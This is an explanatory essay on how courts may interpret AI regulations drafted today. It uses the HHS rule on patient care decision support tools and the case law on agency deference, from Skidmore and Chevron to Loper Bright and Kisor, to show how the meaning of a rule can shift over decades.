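# How courts decades from now will read the AI regulations drafted today

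## What are the parts of a regulation, and which of them bind?

In United States federal law, a regulation is a rule that an agency issues under power from Congress. People must obey it much as they must obey a statute, which is a law passed by Congress. Congress tends to write statutes in broad terms and leave the detail to agencies such as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules can stay in force for decades. Courts settle disputes about these rules, often after the officials who drafted them have retired and in circumstances those officials did not foresee. The problem is acute for rules on artificial intelligence, because a judge in 2050 may have to apply the wording of a 2026 rule to machines that did not exist when the agency wrote it.

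A judge interpreting an AI regulation decades from now will have more to read than the rule itself. Agencies publish each new rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, in two parts. The regulatory text is binding and goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, the standing collection of federal rules. The preamble, which comes first and is usually much longer, explains that text and the agency's reasons for it, and does not go into the Code. The agency may later add guidance, such as manuals, letters and web pages, on how it reads or will enforce the rule.

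### One rule from statute to lawsuit

An HHS rule on discrimination in health care is a useful example of how these documents fit together, because one short section governs AI in medicine and opponents have already challenged the rule in court.

| Document | Who writes it | Procedure | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Passage by both houses and, normally, the president's signature | Yes, and it limits what the agency may do |
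| Proposed rule | The agency | Notice in the Federal Register | No |
| Comments | Anyone | Submission before a deadline | No, but the agency must answer the significant ones |
| Regulatory text | The agency | Notice and comment, then publication | Yes, until the agency changes it or a court sets it aside |
| Preamble | The agency | Publication with the rule | No |
| Guidance | The agency | No notice and comment | No |
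| Judgment | A court | A lawsuit | Yes |

The statute is section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, and it authorises the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write rules to carry it out. HHS needs that authorisation because an agency can make binding rules only if a statute allows it to.

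HHS published its proposal on August 4, 2022. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs federal rulemaking, requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, name its legal authority and let the public comment in writing, a procedure called notice and comment. One provision would have barred hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities" from discriminating through "clinical algorithms", and HHS asked whether it should also cover AI and machine learning. The final rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), reports 85,280 comments, of which 70,337 were copies of form letters from 30 campaigns. Some commenters wanted a definition that named AI. Others wanted HHS to limit the provision to flowcharts and clinical algorithms and exclude AI.

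In the final rule, published on May 6, 2024, HHS replaced "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools". The binding text, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines these as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decision-making. Section 92.210 forbids covered entities to discriminate through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find the tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The section is about 120 words long, and neither it nor the definition mentions artificial intelligence.

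In the preamble, which runs to about 170 pages, HHS confirms that AI systems count as tools when they support clinical decisions, and that autonomous systems count too. Software for billing, patient scheduling or staffing does not count when it has nothing to do with clinical decisions. HHS also lists what its civil rights office may weigh in judging whether a hospital has made reasonable efforts to identify risky tools: the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating what it buys. None of this appears in the Code. Career civil servants often write such explanations. *Loper Bright's Impact*, a post on the blog Notice & Comment, draws on interviews with nineteen current and former agency employees who had done this work,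 all of them career staff.

Guidance is the easiest layer to add or remove. The APA exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment, so an agency can post or withdraw its reading of a rule without going through that process. Covered entities had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the duties to identify and mitigate risk. The binding text did not change as that date approached, but the American College of Radiology told its members that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and that the department's enforcement plans had become less clear.

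Tennessee and other states sued over the parts of the rule that treat discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, began with the words of the statute, which let HHS prohibit discrimination on the ground prohibited by Title IX, a 1972 law on sex discrimination in education. On October 22, 2025, the court held that HHS had exceeded its statutory authority and vacated (voided) the provisions to the extent that they covered gender identity. Section 92.210 is not on the list of vacated provisions that HHS published in the Federal Register (2026), and the rule has a severability clause, under which the remainder survives if a court strikes down a part. The published notice of the judgment is not binding, and by its own terms it "creates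 no legal obligations and no legal rights".

Even the Code needs some care. In July 2026, almost nine months after the judgment, the eCFR still printed the vacated words.

### Is the rule valid, and what does it mean?

The Mississippi case concerned the rule's validity, meaning whether HHS had lawfully made it. In other cases the parties accept that a rule is lawful but disagree about what it requires. Section 706 of the APA gives courts both tasks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), judges must decide all relevant questions of law and "determine the meaning or applicability of the terms of an agency action".

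A rule can be invalid because the statute does not authorise it, because the agency skipped a required procedure, or because the agency's reasoning was so poor that its decision was, in the APA's words, "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges decide for themselves what the statute means, but where it leaves a policy choice to the agency, they ask only whether the agency chose reasonably. The preamble is the main evidence of whether it did. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) that the preamble is part of the record before the court and an authoritative account of the agency's reasons at the time. Guidance written afterwards does little to help the agency defend its choice, since courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when adopting it. Even a thorough preamble cannot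 give the agency power that the statute withholds.

The preamble can still help show what the binding text means. Suppose that in 2040 a hospital lets an AI system decide, with no doctor involved, which patients receive a scarce treatment, and HHS opens a case under section 92.210. The hospital argues that its system does not "support" clinical decision-making, because it makes the decisions itself. The definition does not plainly rule out that argument, but the preamble does, because HHS wrote there that the section covers autonomous tools. The hospital can reply that HHS could have put the word "autonomous" in the binding definition and did not. HHS can reply that it published its explanation with the rule, long before this dispute. How much weight the explanation should get depends partly on the deference doctrines, the rules on when courts accept an agency's reading, which the Supreme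 Court revised in 2019 and again in 2024.

In *Preambles as Guidance*, the law professor Kevin Stack defends this second use of the preamble, arguing that preambles were always meant both to justify a rule and to explain its meaning and application. Stack thinks the explanatory passages deserve more authority than other guidance because they belong to the agency's formal statement and go through rigorous internal vetting. Stack would also oblige agencies to act consistently with these passages, and proposes that agencies or the White House adopt a requirement to revise them only as publicly as they were first issued. Such passages are also valuable because of their timing. ACUS pointed out in an earlier recommendation on guidance that when an agency issues explanations together with a rule, the public learns from the start how the agency understands it, rather than years later or during an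 enforcement case.

### Why a "concise general statement" runs to hundreds of pages

For the preamble to a final rule, the APA requires only "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The Attorney General explained in 1945 that the phrase did not call for an elaborate analysis, and compared the statement to the "whereas" clauses at the head of an executive order. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) traces how the statement grew.

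In the 1940s agencies made most of their policy by deciding individual cases, and courts often refused to hear a challenge to a rule before the agency had enforced it. Congress assumed that if a rule's factual basis came into question, the parties would bring the evidence to court. In the 1960s agencies turned to general rules, and in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* the Supreme Court made it easier for companies to sue before enforcement. Many of these suits went straight to courts of appeals, which do not normally take evidence and so needed a written explanation to review. In *Automotive Parts & Accessories Association v. Boyd* (1968) the federal appeals court in Washington warned agencies that its judges would not search the record to work out the issues and reasons for themselves.

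Agencies responded by writing more. Judges developed hard look review, in which they check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence, alternatives and objections. In its *Vermont Yankee* decision of 1978, the Supreme Court tried to stop lower courts from inventing extra procedures, but they kept demanding full explanations by tying the demand to the wording of the APA. Opponents learned to file long, detailed comments and sue over any the agency failed to answer. Since the 1970s the average rule has grown from about two pages of the Federal Register to about ten. According to ACUS, other statutes and presidential orders have added to what agencies must write by requiring analyses of costs and benefits, of effects on small businesses and on state, local and tribal governments, and of paperwork.

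A long preamble does not guarantee that a rule will survive in court. In 2023 the SEC issued a 209-page rule on companies that buy back their own shares, with 30 pages of changes to rules and forms and 179 pages of justification. A federal appeals court still found that the SEC had failed to respond to comments and to analyse costs and benefits properly. Moffa's earlier research, which Phillips and Moffa cite, found no significant link between the length of a preamble and a rule's survival in court. That result does not show that explanation is useless, since agencies probably write most when they expect a legal challenge.

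Agencies have written preambles chiefly to defend rules against early lawsuits, so a reader who later consults one for the meaning of a word will often find the relevant remark inside a reply to a particular comment. For example, HHS confirmed that section 92.210 covers AI while replying to commenters who had asked for a definition. Phillips and Moffa would let agencies write shorter preambles and use internal memoranda and emails to prove their reasoning to courts. That might help rules survive, but it would also leave less public explanation for a judge who wants to know, decades later, what a term was supposed to include.

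### Why AI makes the problem sharp

In late 2026, the law on AI includes the European Union's AI Act, statutes in states such as California and New York, federal rules for particular sectors such as section 92.210, executive orders, and agency guidance. Bills on the most capable models are pending in Congress.

Much of the vocabulary in these texts is new. HHS closed its comment period on October 3, 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so no commenter could have had that product in mind. By the time of the final rule, the department had dropped its original term. A companion HHS rule of January 2024, on software for health records, introduced the phrase "predictive decision support intervention". Its drafters had to explain that "intervention" referred to such things as alerts and dashboards, rather than to medical treatment, which is how a doctor would read the word.

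AI products change faster than rules can. HHS declined to make hospitals tell patients which decision tools they use, partly because hospitals may change them so often. The National Health Law Program, in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, praised the rule's broad language, arguing that protection must evolve with the technology. The advocacy group has a point, but broad language also leaves more of the decision to later interpreters, who may belong to an administration with the opposite policy.

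HHS issued its first rule under Section 1557 in 2016, replaced large parts of it in 2020 and wrote the present rule in 2024. The 2024 preamble cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. HHS also told hospitals in the preamble that the companion rule's disclosure requirements for software developers would help them learn what their tools measure. HHS has since proposed removing or revising some of the certification criteria for health software as a deregulatory measure, with comments due by February 27, 2026.

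## Who decides what an unclear statute or regulation means?

Judges have developed one line of cases for unclear statutes, which matter when someone disputes a rule's validity, and another for unclear regulations. In both, judges can settle the meaning themselves or defer to the agency by accepting any reasonable reading it offers.

If courts defer to an agency's interpretation of a long-lasting rule, the officials in office at the time of the lawsuit can change what the rule requires without amending its text. If courts interpret the rule themselves, an early judgment tends to fix its meaning. The Supreme Court has changed its position on deference more than once since the 1940s.

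### Statutes: from Skidmore to Loper Bright

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), employees who stayed at their workplace overnight to answer fire alarms claimed overtime pay for the hours they spent waiting. The lower courts ruled that waiting could not count as work. The Supreme Court reversed, and considered how much weight to give the views of the Labor Department official who administered the overtime law. It held that those views did not bind judges but deserved what lawyers call Skidmore weight, which depends on how thorough and well reasoned the views are, how consistent they are with earlier and later statements, and anything else that gives them "power to persuade".

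According to the history in the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges had long generally respected officials' readings of the law without being bound by them. In 1827 the Court gave great respect to the reading that officials adopted when they first put a law into effect, and in 1878 it explained that such officials usually knew the subject well and had often drafted the law themselves. But in 1840 it had made clear that a judge did not have to adopt the view of a head of department. In a few cases in the 1940s the Court went further and accepted an agency's decision on how a broad word applied to particular facts, such as whether newspaper sellers were "employees" under labour law.

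*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) changed how courts reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. The Clean Air Act regulates each "stationary source" of pollution, and in 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose to treat a whole industrial plant as one source, as if a bubble with a single vent covered it. The Supreme Court upheld that choice with a two-step test. Judges first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to find out whether Congress had settled the exact question, and if it had, they enforced the answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if they would have chosen another. The Court deferred to the EPA even though the agency had changed its reading over the years.

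In *Chevron*, the justices reasoned that filling gaps in a statute means making policy, that the EPA understood a complicated subject, and that agencies answer to the public through the president. The Court later added a presumption that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency will administer, it wants the agency to resolve it. In *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the law professor Craig (2025) puts the number of court decisions citing *Chevron* at more than 18,000, or over one a day for forty years.

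The Court soon began to add exceptions. From 2001 it largely confined Chevron deference to readings that an agency adopted through notice and comment or a formal hearing. It also withheld deference on questions of great economic and political significance, a limit that grew into the major questions doctrine.

*National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005) extended the agencies' power further. The Court held that when an agency interpreted an ambiguous statute differently from an earlier court, the agency's reading prevailed unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. An agency that changed its interpretation without explanation risked a finding that it had acted arbitrarily, but it could still receive deference despite the change.

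*Loper Bright* arose from a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that required some herring boats to pay for the observers they had to carry. The fisheries statute expressly provided for industry-paid observers in certain other fisheries but did not mention Atlantic herring. A federal appeals court found the statute at least partly ambiguous, moved to step two of *Chevron* and upheld the rule. On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Chevron*. It returned the cases to the lower courts without deciding whether the fishing rule was lawful.

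Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion relied on section 706 of the APA. That section requires judges to review an agency's fact-finding and policy choices deferentially, but it tells them to decide questions of law and does not instruct them to defer on those. The Court also rejected the presumption that Congress intends agencies to resolve unclear statutes, reasoning that many ambiguities are accidental. In its view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed at enactment, and a reading that is not the best "is not permissible".

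The government had defended *Chevron* by arguing that agencies have expertise, that deference keeps federal law uniform across the country, and that policy choices belong to officials who answer to voters. Justice Kagan made similar arguments in dissent. Roberts replied that courts had handled technical statutes before 1984 with help from the parties and the agency, that uniformity is worth little if the uniform reading is wrong, and that choosing the best reading of a law is legal work even when the law is unclear. The expertise argument is probably strongest on subjects such as AI, where a judge may not know how engineers use a term. Under *Loper Bright*, the agency can still explain the term to the judge, but the judge does not have to accept the explanation.

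Suppose that in 2026 Congress requires AI developers to report every "serious incident" but does not define the phrase. In 2028 the agency reads it to include near misses. In 2034, under a new president, the agency drops them, and in 2050 it wants to include them again. Under Chevron deference, a court would have accepted each of these readings, provided it was reasonable, and a court ruling in 2030 would not necessarily have stopped the agency from changing course. Under *Loper Bright*, a court now asks what the phrase meant when Congress enacted it, and the court's answer stands until Congress amends the statute or a higher court disagrees. The court would also give the agency's views less weight because they had changed.

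### Regulations: from Seminole Rock to Kisor

The current test for when courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation comes from the Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the justices also argued at length about the origins of that deference.

Deference to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation dates from *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), a case about wartime price controls. The Supreme Court said that if the meaning of a regulation was in doubt, the agency's interpretation had "controlling weight unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". The Court had already concluded from the words alone that the agency was right. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Kisor* that the agency had announced its interpretation together with the regulation, distributed it widely and kept to it, which would have given it weight under *Skidmore*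 too. The Court did not repeat the phrase about controlling weight until 1965. After that, judges applied it to more and more agencies, often with little explanation.

*Auer v. Robbins* (1997) gave the doctrine its usual name. Police officers wanted overtime pay, which Labor Department regulations denied to employees on a salary. Under the regulations, pay was not a salary if it was "subject to" reduction for the quality of the work. The police manual allowed deductions for misconduct. Four federal appeals courts had held that the possibility of such deductions was enough, while two had required that employers make them in practice. The Supreme Court asked the Labor Department to file a brief and deferred to the interpretation in it. The agency was not a party, so the justices saw no reason to doubt that the brief reflected its considered judgment.

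In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), another dispute about overtime, the Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading because it would have made employers liable, without fair warning, for a long-standing practice the department had never addressed. The Court held that an agency gets no deference for a position adopted because it is convenient in litigation. Under the standard from *Skidmore*, such a reading carries weight only to the extent that it persuades the court.

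James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs refused. He reopened the claim in 2006, and the department granted the benefits, but only from that date. A regulation allowed back payment if the department found "relevant" service records that it had not considered the first time. Kisor produced two records confirming that he had taken part in a military operation. The department decided they were not relevant because it had refused the claim for lack of a diagnosis and had never doubted that he saw combat. An appeals court found both sides' readings of "relevant" reasonable, so it deferred to the department.

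The Supreme Court declined to overrule *Auer*, but it sent Kisor's case back because the appeals court had deferred too quickly. A court must now work through these conditions in order:

1. The regulation must be genuinely ambiguous. The court has to study its text, structure, history and purpose as carefully as it would with no agency involved, and if this yields an answer, the court must enforce it.
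2. The agency's reading must be reasonable, which means that it falls within the range of meanings the court's own study has left open.
3. The reading must be the agency's authoritative or official position. Staff memoranda published in the Federal Register have qualified, whereas a speech by a mid-level official has not.
4. The reading must draw on the agency's substantive expertise. Whether a jar of pâté counts as a liquid at an airport checkpoint is a question about security risk, so the transport security agency can help with it. An ordinary term of property law, or the award of a lawyer's fee, is more naturally a matter for judges.
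5. The reading must reflect fair and considered judgment. The court should not defer to an argument devised for the lawsuit, to an after-the-fact defence of what the agency did, or to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people who have to comply.

The Court added that the last three conditions, which concern the source and character of the agency's reading, are not an exhaustive test. It also noted that an agency gets no deference on its reading of a regulation that merely repeats Congress's words, because the agency has added nothing of its own to interpret. This exception matters to anyone who drafts a rule by copying definitions out of a statute.

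Only four justices endorsed the reasons for deferring to an agency at all. Justice Kagan, writing for them, compared an unclear regulation to an unclear memo, which a reader would naturally ask its author to explain. She admitted that this reasoning weakens when much time has passed between the rule and the interpretation, especially if the agency has said something different in between. The reasoning would therefore be weaker if an agency in 2050 announced a new reading of a 2026 rule. Few if any of the drafters would still be there to consult, and the Court has rarely deferred to a reading that conflicts with an earlier one.

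The justices also disagreed about how deference affects drafting. Critics, including the late Justice Scalia, had argued that Auer deference tempts agencies to write vague rules and fill in the meaning later. Kagan answered that nobody had produced a regulation written vaguely for that reason. She thought agencies had stronger reasons to write clearly, because a vague rule is more likely to lose in court and a later administration can reinterpret it to suit itself. For an AI rule that a future president may dislike, reinterpretation is the more serious danger. Gorsuch, joined in most parts by three other justices, called Auer deference a systematic bias towards the government and predicted that the Court would have to return to the subject.

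Chief Justice Roberts cast the fifth vote to keep *Auer* and joined only the parts of Kagan's opinion on precedent and on the limits of deference. He thought that when a court should defer under the new conditions, the agency's reading would usually be one that ought to persuade it anyway.

*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, but the two fit together awkwardly. One sentence of section 706 covers the interpretation of both statutes and regulations. Justice Kagan's plurality in *Kisor* read it as leaving room for deference. Five years later, the *Loper Bright* majority read its words on statutes as requiring courts to exercise independent judgment. Craig found that lower courts have begun to diverge on what this means for Auer deference. Several appeals courts, though, kept applying it in the second half of 2024, mostly to the commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines.

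### What Loper Bright left to agencies

Since 2024, courts have still been able to give weight to an agency's reading of a statute under *Skidmore*. The Supreme Court said such a reading is especially useful evidence of what the statute means when the agency issued it at about the time of the statute and has held to it ever since. An agency's view may also be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. The Court also left in place its earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the ruling on the EPA's bubble, even though they had relied on *Chevron*.

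The most valuable power agencies kept is delegated discretion. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice, and the Court described three ways Congress does this.

| What Congress delegates | The Court's illustration | How it might look in an AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| Power to define a term | Nuclear plants must report a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" | "Frontier model, as the Secretary defines that term by regulation" |
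| Power to fill up the details of a scheme | A phrase from an 1825 decision, with no modern statute cited | "The Secretary shall establish procedures for reporting incidents" |
| Power to apply a flexible word | The EPA must regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary" | "Developers shall adopt appropriate safeguards, as the Secretary determines" |

In each case the judge must still check that the Constitution allows the delegation, determine its limits, and make sure that the agency reasoned properly within them. But the agency does not have to show that it chose the best option within those limits.

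Craig describes three trial court rulings on mobile phones that show how these grounds overlap. A 1991 statute protects "residential" telephone subscribers from unwanted sales calls. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that mobile users could join the national do-not-call list and presumed that those who did were residential subscribers. After *Loper Bright*, defendants in private lawsuits argued that a mobile phone could not be residential. A New York judge interpreted the statute independently and rejected the argument, while noting that consumers and firms had relied on the FCC's position for two decades. A California judge held that Congress had given the FCC discretion to work out the details, and also found its long-standing view persuasive. An Ohio judge gave similar reasons. Craig doubts that courts would have accepted the FCC's reading so readily if it had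 first been announced in 2024.

### Does a general power to make rules count?

Many statutes authorise an agency to make whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, without naming a particular term for it to define. Whether such a clause gives the agency the discretion that *Loper Bright* protects is now disputed. In a 2025 article, the law professors Kristin Hickman and Amy Wildermuth divide delegations into specific, general and hybrid ones, and point out that none of the Supreme Court's examples of delegations that call for deferential review is general.

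The question came up in *U.S. Dep't of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. Americare pays people there to look after elderly or disabled clients at home, and at least 95 percent of these carers look after members of their own family. In 1974 Congress exempted workers who provide "companionship services" from minimum wage and overtime law, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". The Labor Department's 1975 regulations let agencies like Americare use the exemption, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that position in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). In 2013 the department reversed itself because home care had become a large industry and it wanted the workers to have overtime pay.

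Americare argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined *Coke*. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, noting that *Loper Bright* had cited this very exemption as an example of an express delegation. The court then applied the three checks. The delegation was constitutional because Congress had given the Secretary a guiding principle, namely to define and delimit certain terms. The new rule fell within the delegation because *Coke* had already held that the treatment of outside employers was one of the details left to the department. The department had also explained its change of course by describing how the industry had changed.

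The judges disagreed over a neighbouring exemption for live-in domestic workers, which does not expressly delegate any power to the Secretary. The majority held that the Secretary's power extended to this exemption wherever the two exemptions covered the same workers. The Labor Department had offered a simpler basis for that power, a clause authorising the Secretary to make "necessary" rules under the 1974 amendments. In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether that clause gave the Secretary any further discretion.

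Judge John Bush agreed with the result because *Coke* required it, but wrote separately to argue that general clauses like this one do not authorise binding rules at all. Drawing on earlier work by the legal scholars Thomas Merrill and Kathryn Watts, he said that lawyers in the first years of the APA took such clauses to cover only procedural rules and non-binding statements of interpretation. The Supreme Court stopped enforcing this limit in the 1960s and 1970s, and agencies then claimed binding powers they had never thought they had. He believes *Loper Bright* obliges courts to enforce the limit again. He also thinks agencies would reverse themselves less often if Congress had to grant each binding power expressly.

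Neither of the other two judges joined that part of Judge Bush's opinion, and courts have treated general clauses as a source of binding rules for decades. The issue still matters for AI because the HHS rule on patient care decision support tools rests on a general clause in section 1557, which does not mention software. If the Supreme Court adopted Judge Bush's view, HHS would have to find a more specific power for the rule, or the rule would be only a statement of opinion.

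A drawback of a specific delegation is that the agency can later change its position. The Labor Department let home-care agencies claim the exemption for nearly forty years and then barred them from it under the same statutory words, and federal courts upheld both positions. Under *Loper Bright*, an agency without delegated discretion may have to keep to the statute's single best meaning even when circumstances change, but an agency with that discretion can reverse itself if it gives good reasons. An express power to define "frontier model" would therefore protect a 2026 definition from a judge who preferred another one, but it would also let a 2034 administration replace the definition through a new rulemaking.

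### How often agencies win

Researchers have tried to measure how much these standards matter by counting how often courts accept an agency's reading. For the *Chevron* era, the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) compares their results with 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. It was written for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation. Craig's count covers the first six months and includes all 111 federal appeals court decisions that cited *Loper Bright* and the 121 trial court decisions that seriously discussed it.

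| Study | Cases | Agency success |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Walker | Court applied Chevron deference | 77.4% |
| Barnett and Walker | Court applied Skidmore weight | 56% |
| Craig | Direct challenges to new rules | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Craig | Agency orders, including permits and enforcement | 54 of 76 (71%) |
| Goodwin and Holm | All cases | 52 of 91 (57%) |
| Goodwin and Holm | An earlier Chevron ruling settled the meaning | 5 of 5 |
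| Goodwin and Holm | Court found the statute unambiguous | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Court found delegated discretion | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Goodwin and Holm | Court chose the best reading without finding a delegation | 27 of 49 (55%) |

Some of the 21-point gap in the Chevron era probably has a cause other than deference. Judges chose which standard to apply, and after 2001 they mostly reserved Chevron deference for readings that had gone through notice and comment or a formal hearing. They gave Skidmore weight to letters, manuals and other informal statements. Agencies prepare formal rules more carefully, and would probably have won more of the cases about them under any test.

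Craig's most striking figure is for new rules, which courts ruled against in 31 of 37 decisions, or 83.8 percent of the time. This does not show that *Loper Bright* raised the failure rate to that level. The count includes temporary orders, in which a judge only predicts who will win, and it counts a rule several times if several courts considered it. For example, twenty-six states challenged a single Education Department rule on sex discrimination. Of the ten federal courts that had considered it, all but a trial court in Alabama blocked it, and an appeals court reversed the Alabama decision. Some of the other courts had blocked the rule before *Loper Bright*. Challengers can often choose where to sue, and they prefer sympathetic courts. Craig concedes that many of the rules would have been vulnerable in any case, and the study has no matching count for the months before *Loper Bright*.

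Comparing challenges to rules with challenges to agency orders is more informative, because the same courts decided both in the same months. Orders usually apply a statute routinely, while a new rule is more likely to take the statute in a new direction, and judges more often treated a challenge to a rule as a question about the agency's basic authority. The cases still differ in who brings them, since those who contest an order are often individuals or single companies, while a group of states or a trade association usually picks the rules it thinks it can defeat.

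Goodwin and Holm define a win more narrowly, as a court's agreement with the agency's reading of the statute, so some of the 52 winning agencies still lost their rules on other grounds. They suggest that agencies should try to persuade judges that a statute confers discretion, because agencies won 89 percent of the cases in which judges found that it did. But a judge who reaches that conclusion while deciding a case has already accepted the agency's main argument. Judges who call a statute unambiguous often do so while ruling against the agency. An agency that made the discretion argument in a weaker case could not expect to win 89 percent of the time.

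Courts used the Skidmore factors in only 15 of the 49 cases where they looked for the best reading and found no delegation. Agencies won eight of those 15, about the same share as in the whole group. Some judges treat the factors as optional and others as compulsory, and a few have used them against an agency that had departed from its past practice. The sample is too small to rule out an effect from Skidmore weight, but agencies should not expect it to save many of their readings.

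All three counts leave out disputes that never reached a judgment. After a change in doctrine, agencies may drop their boldest plans and challengers may bring weaker cases, and either response would change the win rate even if judges thought the same way as before. The evidence still suggests that agencies seem to win somewhat less often than they did under Chevron deference, that they do well where Congress gave them a choice, and that a settled practice is safer in court than a new rule.

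### Planning for the next change

The Supreme Court decided *Skidmore* in 1944, *Chevron* in 1984 and *Loper Bright* in 2024. Deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations began with a remark in a 1945 price-control case and was common by the 1990s, and the Court set strict conditions on it in 2019. At that pace, the law on deference will probably change substantially at least once more while a rule written in 2026 is still in force.

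The Court could extend the reasoning of *Loper Bright* to regulations and overrule *Kisor*, or Congress could bring deference back. The majority in *Loper Bright* relied on the APA and did not rule on the constitutional objections, and the Congressional Research Service lists writing *Chevron* into law among Congress's options. Justice Thomas believes that *Chevron* deference violates the Constitution, which would rule out that option, but the Court's opinion did not adopt his view.

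Drafters have relied on doctrines of interpretation that courts later abandoned or narrowed, which gave courts more control over the meaning of text that had not changed. If a congressional drafter left a term vague in 1990, expecting the agency to settle it, that decision has in effect belonged to the courts since 2024. An agency lawyer may have left a regulation vague in 1998, relying on *Auer*, but after 2019 the agency's later explanation had to meet all the conditions in *Kisor* before a court would defer to it.

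Clear wording is the safest protection, because courts must apply a plain answer in the text under *Chevron*, *Kisor* and *Loper Bright* alike. Where the wording leaves a question open, an explanation that the agency publishes with the rule and never contradicts has carried weight with courts since at least 1944.

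## Does a preamble count when a court reads a rule?

American courts usually treat a preamble as evidence of what an unclear regulation means. They do not let an agency use it to contradict clear regulatory text or to impose duties the text leaves out, and they have resisted attempts to override state law through a preamble alone. Judges tend to ask whether the text is clear before they turn to the preamble, and they often disagree about the answer, so it is hard to predict how much a particular preamble will matter.

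*Interpreting Regulations* (Stack, 2012) collects cases in which courts relied on an agency's explanation of its rule. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court drew on the SEC's published reasons when it found a rule on secret information about takeover bids to be a reasonable way to prevent fraud. In *Talk America v. Michigan Bell* (2011), it relied on a preamble to interpret a telephone regulation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews many agency rules, has held that a preamble does not control a regulation's meaning but is evidence of how the agency understood the regulation at the time.

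Stack also found that judges were quite inconsistent. In some decisions they used only the text and the standard rules of interpretation, while in others they used the regulation's history, the statute's purpose or the agency's reasons. They seldom explained why they chose one tool over another.

### A coal mine and a telephone bill

The Tenth Circuit's *Peabody Twentymile Mining, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2019) concerned stoppings, the walls that separate fresh air from foul air, in an underground coal mine in Colorado. A 1996 regulation required mines to build permanent stoppings "in a traditionally accepted method" and with proven materials, or to test a new design and show it was at least as strong. The regulation did not define that phrase, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration listed five such methods in the preamble. Peabody stacked concrete blocks, coated their faces and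 sealed the edges with polyurethane foam, a method that was not on the list. It had done this since at least 1991, and no inspector objected until 2014, when one issued a citation that led to a $162 fine.

An administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside the executive branch, treated the list as complete and upheld the fine. The commission that reviews such decisions split two to two, which left the ruling in place. The Tenth Circuit reversed it by two votes to one. Using dictionaries from around 1996, the majority decided that "traditionally accepted" plainly meant approved regularly over time. It found that the foam qualified because the agency had inspected the mine more than 800 times since 1995 without objecting, and had repeatedly approved ventilation plans that mentioned foam. The majority accepted that a preamble can inform interpretation, but it would not add the preamble's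 limits to the rule's text.

Judge Briscoe, dissenting, found the phrase unclear about whether the whole agency had to accept a method, or only a district office or a single inspector, and whether acceptance after 1996 counted. Briscoe therefore consulted the preamble, where the agency had introduced its list with "are" instead of a looser word such as "include", and had required strength tests for anything else. Briscoe would have given the agency's reading Skidmore weight. Auer deference was not available because the company had used foam openly for over two decades and the new position would have taken it by surprise.

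The majority didn't have to decide whether the agency meant its list to be complete, because it had already found its answer in dictionaries. Under *Kisor*, a court must study a regulation's history and purpose before it calls the text ambiguous, and a preamble is an obvious source for both. A lawyer can therefore argue that judges should look at the preamble sooner than the Tenth Circuit did. The Tenth Circuit decided the mining case three weeks after *Kisor*, and neither opinion in the case discussed *Kisor*.

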